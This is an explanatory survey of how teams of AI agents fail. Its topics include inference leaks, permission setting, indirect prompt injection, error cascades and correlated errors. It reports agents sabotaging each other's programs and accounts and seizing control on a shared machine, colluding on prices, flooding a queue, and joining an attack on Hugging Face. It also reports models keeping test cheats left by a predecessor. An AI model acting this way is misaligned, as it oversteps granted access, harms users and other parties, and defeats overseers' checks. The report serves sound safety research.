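The orchestrator starts two sub-agents and tells both to report averages only for groups of at least five people. One calculates the average rating for the whole department, which is 7.0. The other calculates the average for employees with more than a year's service, which is 7.5. Both have followed their instructions, and the orchestrator puts both figures in the report. Any reader can now work out the new employee's rating:

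11 × 7.0 − 10 × 7.5 = 77 − 75 = 2

A single agent could make the same mistake, but it would have both averages in its context. Giving sub-agents separate contexts stops errors from spreading, but it also keeps either sub-agent from noticing this problem. Checking either reply alone would reveal nothing wrong, so someone would have to check the complete report and would need to know the rule and the size of both groups.

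*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies this kind of leak, in which someone combines harmless answers from several agents to learn something private. It proposes two defences. Each agent can consider what the person asking might be trying to infer, or the agents can discuss a request and vote on whether to block it. Discussion would probably work better for the survey, because neither sub-agent knows what the other will report.

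### Why approving each part is not enough

Software features that work well separately can fail when combined. For example, two automatic out-of-office replies are each harmless, but they could trigger each other endlessly. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) applies this old software engineering problem to the harnesses around language models, where changes that pass their own tests can be unsafe in combination.

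Safety training has mostly governed how one model responds to one input, not how several models behave together, as *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) points out. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) found that models which refuse harmful requests on their own do not reliably refuse them when one model delegates work to another.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that separate tests cannot settle the matter in general. Their proof uses two kinds of very simple agent, each with a number k:

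- Sender k sends the number k to the other agent and stops.
- Receiver k runs a forbidden program if it receives the number k. Otherwise it stops.

Each of these agents is safe alone, because a sender never runs anything and a receiver without a partner gets no message. Sender 1 is also safe when paired with receiver 2, but not with receiver 1.

A regulator cannot make a list of approved agents such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both would have to be on it. Sender 2 and receiver 1 would have to be on it for the same reason. The list would then include both sender 1 and receiver 1, which together run the forbidden program.

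The regulator could still keep a more cautious list, approving only agents that never run the forbidden program, whatever message they receive. This would exclude many agents that are harmless in practice. Even then, Franco and Gershenson show that two agents can sometimes produce the same result as a forbidden program by running two permitted ones in sequence.

Testing the whole system avoids these problems, but the work grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has 1,000 possible states, three agents have a billion combined states. Franco and Gershenson prove that, in the worst case, a large team can be extremely hard to check even when each member is simple enough to check completely. Their proofs use agents invented for the purpose, so they do not show that a typical team is unsafe. Franco and Gershenson also do not claim that safe agents are impossible to build.

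### Giving a sub-agent only what it needs

A harness can give each sub-agent a list of files it may open and tools it may use, and block everything else. Security engineers call this least privilege. The limits hold even if a sub-agent misunderstands a message or misbehaves. But in many teams the orchestrator writes the list, and it tends to allow more access than the sub-agent needs.

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as orchestrators on 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering. Every orchestrator commanded the same team of smaller models. The researchers measured what share of the files each sub-agent had permission to open were actually opened by it. The highest average for any orchestrator was 49.2%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. A similar measure for tools was around 70% to 80% for most models.

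The extra permissions did not help the teams complete more tasks. Orchestrators did better when the rule was simple. All but the weakest withheld editing tools from read-only sub-agents at least 92% of the time.

Sub-agents also tried to open files outside their permissions, and the harness blocked them. This happened 0.48 times per sub-agent when GPT-5.5 was the orchestrator and 5.78 times when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was. The sub-agents were the same, so the difference comes from how the orchestrators managed them. Some orchestrators may have assigned tasks without granting access to the files those tasks required.

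The main measure is flawed because it counts the files a sub-agent opened rather than the files it needed. An orchestrator would get a perfect score if its sub-agent simply opened every file.

### Learning to set permissions

The difference between opening a file and needing it also makes permissions hard to learn. A successful trajectory may show a sub-agent reading five files when one would have been enough. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a study from November, gets the missing information from Agent Skills, which are packages of written instructions and files for particular kinds of job. The method has four steps:

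1. The model GLM-5.2 reads a Skill and invents a concrete task. It creates the input files and writes a procedure that names the tools and files needed at each step.
2. A teacher agent does the task with the procedure in its context. It delegates some of the steps and sets each sub-agent's permissions. The harness restricts access to the relevant files, so a wrong permission can make a step fail.
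3. A judge that has not seen the procedure checks the result, the permissions and whether the agent really used the Skill.
4. The researchers remove the procedure from the accepted trajectories and train a smaller model to imitate them. That model has to learn to infer permissions from the task alone.

The teacher produced 4,413 trajectories, and the judge accepted 2,871. The teacher and judge both ran on GLM-5.2, so the researchers also had GPT-6 Sol judge a sample of 100. The two judges agreed on 91% of the overall verdicts.

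The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models and tested them on ClawArena-Team. They also trained the larger one on three weaker versions of the data:

| Model and training | Tasks completed | Tool precision | File precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 38.8% | 48.1% | 21.7% |
| 4B, full method | 45.0% | 57.3% | 43.9% |
| 35B, original | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
| 35B, full method | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
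| 35B, teacher had no procedure | 53.5% | 63.6% | 38.3% |
| 35B, no judge | 49.2% | 57.7% | 30.5% |
| 35B, permissions deleted from examples | 40.7% | 50.9% | 27.0% |

The larger model was more precise about files than Claude Fable 5, although it completed far fewer tasks (56.6% against 74.4%). Most of its gain in file precision depended on the procedure, without which precision rose by only about three percentage points. Training the larger model on the same amount of data from two other public collections, one about collaboration between agents and one about tool use, lowered its file precision to 22.4% and 24.1%. Training on delegation or tool use alone does not seem to teach restraint.

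One test task was to decide whether satellite images, survey measurements and a legal document supported a reported boundary change. The original model gave its legal analyst sub-agent a whole folder of documents and three tools, while the trained model gave its analyst one PDF and a reading tool. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task and the original completed four, though each was run only once.

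Training on trajectories weakened parts of the 2023 argument, but here it taught an orchestrator to set tighter limits. A learned habit is still less dependable than a fixed rule, and on average the trained model's sub-agents did not open about 40% of the files they were allowed to open. ClawArena-Team also has a fixed rule that an orchestrator cannot grant access to a file it isn't allowed to open itself.

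Limiting each sub-agent to the files it needed would not have prevented the leak in the staff survey, because both needed the employees' ratings to calculate their averages.

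## Failures that arise between agents and their tools

Even a sub-agent with tight permissions has to read what its tools and other agents send it. This material enters the same context as its instructions, so a false statement from another agent, or a command a stranger has hidden in a web page, can change what the model does next. A user can also paste a misleading document into a plain language model, but the worst result there is a bad reply. Agents in a team often run on the same weights, so they also tend to make the same mistake at once.

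Three comparisons help find the cause of a failure. If the failure disappears when one agent has all the information and does all the work, it came from delegation. If it disappears when the agents run on different models, it came from using copies of the same model. If the agent still makes the mistake but does no damage when it can only write text, the damage came from its permissions. Researchers have rarely made all three comparisons for the same failure, so they often infer the cause from how an experiment was set up.

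### Hostile text in a tool's result

In the attack on the office assistant, an instruction on a web page gets an agent to send private files to a stranger. Security researchers call attacks like this indirect prompt injection. Attackers often hide the instruction from human readers. The harness can label the page as a tool result, and developers can train the model to treat tool results only as information. But the model learns this from examples, and sometimes it still follows the instruction.

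Some web pages already contain hidden instructions for agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches of the public web by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Some of the instructions were pranks, such as telling an agent to tweet like a bird. Forcepoint also found a page with a complete PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments. In Google's scans, malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

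*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attempted 272,000 such attacks against 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an attacker can try many times. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

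The user may not notice a successful attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of these attacks, a judge model classified an average of 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. GPT-5 often treated the hostile instructions as part of its task and carried them out along with the user's request. It completed the user's request in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a completed request doesn't show that the agent ignored the attack.

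Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. No attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. OpenAI said the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

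Even a single agent with a search tool is vulnerable to this failure, and some strategies in the competition worked against several families of models. The agent is vulnerable because the tool brings in outside text, and how much damage can result depends on the agent's permissions. Forcepoint considers a browser agent that can only summarise pages low-risk, but one that can send emails, run commands or make payments a high-value target.

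### How far one error spreads

Errors can spread through a team without an attacker. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted how many other agents came to rely on it. They tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. In five, the error eventually reached every agent, even in some teams that had a reviewer.

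Their model of the spread starts from a probability β that one agent's message leads a reader to adopt the error in a given round. If k of the agents that someone reads have already adopted it, the chance that the reader adopts it too is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

For teams in which all agents message each other, the best-fitting value of β was 0.37. This means that one mistaken agent has a 37% chance of passing the error to another agent, and with three mistaken agents, the chance that at least one does so is 75%. Agents almost never recovered, and in the fitted model their chance of dropping the error in any round was at most 2.5%.

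In a hierarchy, how far an error spreads depends heavily on which agent it starts with. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, in which a manager directs several workers. An error that started with the manager had an infection rate of 100% in both. One that started with a worker had a rate of 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A manager can stop a worker's error by not passing it on, but the workers all depend on what the manager tells them.

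Correcting an error early reduces the amount of work based on it. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second message, the agents had produced an average of one round of work based on the error, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth message. The main experiment may be close to a worst case, though, because the notice was in the first agent's own instructions, which models usually give more weight than a message from another agent.

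*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors in agents' input affect a team's accuracy. The study ran three Qwen models in six kinds of team, including a hierarchy, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. An error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. An error in one agent's input lowered it by only about two to four points.

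Teams that were accurate when their shared input was correct could still lose much of that accuracy when it was wrong. The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement, but its teams lost between 21 and 33 points. With the 14-billion-weight model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a team whose agents all exchanged messages, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that worked through rounds of feedback.

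Finding the faulty agent is difficult because every agent downstream of it also performs worse. Yu and colleagues estimated how much of each agent's decline was inherited from the agents before it, then picked the agent with the largest unexplained decline. This method found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most.

Delegation allows errors to spread from one agent to the next. It does not fully explain the large losses from a faulty shared input, because false text can also mislead a single agent working alone. Each team in Yu's experiment ran on one model, so the results do not show whether a team of different models would have caught more of the errors.

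### Copies that fail together

Developers often run several copies of a model and compare their answers. This catches errors only if the copies go wrong on different questions. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give the example of two judgements, each right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, both judgements are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the errors always coincide, both are wrong 20% of the time, and the second judgement catches no errors.

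Shared errors can also help. If a job fails when either judgement is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors but only 20% of the time with shared ones. Copies of one model are poor at checking each other, but they can do better than a team of different models on a job where every part has to be right.

When several agents estimate a number and average their answers, the loss from shared errors is easy to calculate. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then N estimates are worth only

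N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies the same formula to votes, and reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the correlations for small models making rough numerical estimates. With 30 estimates, they give:

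| Source of the estimates | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 30 |
| Different models | 0.591 | 1.65 |
| Copies of one model | 0.906 | 1.10 |

More copies barely help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.10 for these copies.

Stronger models make fewer errors, but when one copy of a stronger model is wrong, the other copies are more likely to be wrong too. In Beaumaster and Schrater's experiments, three copies of a model each tried to infer something about a teammate, such as which convention it followed in the card game Hanabi. The error rate was 32% with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with Claude Opus 5.5. All three copies were wrong 16% of the time with the weaker model and 9% of the time with the stronger one. If the errors had been independent, these figures would have been 3.4% and 0.15%.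 When one copy of the weaker model was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time, compared with about 80% of the time for the stronger model.

Using different models helps only somewhat, because their errors overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. Using copies of one model therefore makes the problem worse, but different models may also have learned the same misconception from similar text.

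### Eighteen agents, one name

Copies of a model also often make the same choices when there is no right answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another of its experiments, a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. The agents in this group could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into the same problems.

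This matters more when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

Asking more often makes sense for one agent if the others don't do the same. Similar agents are likely to have this idea at the same time, and because these agents were allowed to leave programs running, the result was a flood of requests. But different models would have had the same incentive, and Anthropic reports no comparison with a mixed group, so the experiment doesn't show how much the agents' similarity contributed. A shared forum where agents agree on rules might help, depending on how willing the model is to cooperate.

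Anthropic also tested agents as competing sellers. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. In standard economic theory, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, so prices fall towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list.

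Human sellers also collude, so this failure doesn't require copies. But agents that reason alike can find a common price without discussing it. They can only cause this harm if they are allowed to set prices. Similar agents don't always cooperate, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

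### A fact that one member holds

A group of agents can fail even when its members together have all the facts they need. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that every agent knew favoured the wrong option, but the facts that only individual agents knew should have been enough to show that the other option was right.

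In 400 trials per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models scored between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the failure came from dividing the information. Some agents did not mention what only they knew, or did not press the point once the others seemed to agree. The failure required no permissions beyond speaking and voting. Groups of people often make the same mistake.

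An orchestrator could run into this when it asks four sub-agents to assess a supplier. If all four mention the low price but only one adds that the supplier is about to close, the orchestrator has to give the closure more weight than the price.

But sometimes the one source that disagrees is wrong. In a separate test, Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and Anthropic didn't warn the agent that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

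This failure comes from relying on reports that the agent cannot check directly. It doesn't depend on copies either, since the scouts followed a script. Making a model more sceptical of all reports might protect it from the liar, but it could also make it dismiss the one colleague with the decisive fact. The model has to judge each source by its record and by how well its report fits the rest of the evidence.

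### Three rewrites of one program

In the most destructive of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model had incompatible jobs. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language and started with no information about the others. They worked on a shared machine for four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 trials per model.

With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own software to protect it. In most trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the agents never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce. In many successful trials, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

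The 98% figure understates how forcefully Mythos 5 acted, because in some trials one of its agents first won by force and only later restored the others' access. Anthropic concludes that the most capable models are not strictly better at resolving such conflicts and can take forceful action faster. A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest between the three versions. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their users' requests.

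People had given the agents incompatible instructions, and none of the agents was working for another, so delegation did not cause this conflict. The disagreement turned into sabotage because the agents had administrator rights, without which they could have argued but not locked anyone out. Anthropic tested only groups of identical models, so it is unclear whether different models would have fought less.

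Agents can also do harm by cooperating too readily. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the report, the agents knew the attack was outside their task but joined it partly because they were inclined to help their "peers".

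### Ability and teamwork

Newer models are better at some kinds of coordination. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a game together, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of code changes that often conflicted, and abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real work on shared files. The games were bad with every model, including those that coordinated better.

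*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate teamwork from general ability. It tested 18 models on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. Each model did every task alone with all the facts, then in a team where everyone behaved well, and then in a team where a scripted teammate caused a problem. Only tasks a model could solve alone counted towards its score.

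Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning had the best score, 82.2 out of 100. At default settings, the problem teammate lowered scores by 20 to 47 points. Models with almost the same general ability scored up to 11 points apart as teammates. The other live members of the team ran on a fixed set of three models, so these failures do not require a team made up of copies of one model.

The results varied widely between aspects of teamwork. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests on resisting unsafe pressure and on reporting misconduct. They scored 88% when they had to get a decisive fact from a teammate. Anthropic's groups of four scored low in a different setup, where every member ran on the model being tested and the group had to volunteer facts and then win a vote. The benchmark also used newer models.

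Handling conflict was much harder. In these tasks, the model had to divide goods with a teammate to maximize the total value to both. The flagship models found the best division every time when working alone and 84% of the time with a cooperative teammate. When the teammate pushed for its own proposal and threatened to leave, the models reached the best deal only 14% of the time. They nearly always asked what the teammate needed, but in 81% of runs they then accepted its weaker offer. These deals still had 95% of the best possible value on average. In the 13 human negotiations behind some of the tasks, only one pair had found the best deal.

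Conflict was also the only aspect on which models that did better on the others tended to do worse. More reasoning made it worse too, with Claude Opus 5.5 giving in to the pushy teammate in 96% of runs, up from 90% at its default setting. These agents were too accommodating, while those in Anthropic's rewriting experiment were too aggressive, so making models more forceful or more agreeable would not solve both problems.

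Models also had trouble with work they took over from another model. In one set of tasks, a weaker model had already cheated on a test or written a false record, and the model being tested had to continue the work. The flagship models passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same work themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding handovers, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat. Sometimes the model had pointed out the problem but left it in.

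The handover causes this failure, since the same models nearly always succeeded when they started fresh. In a small follow-up, Wu and colleagues showed the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed. Edits the predecessor had made to the test then remained in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17. Code it had written to produce the answer that a faulty test expected remained in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22.
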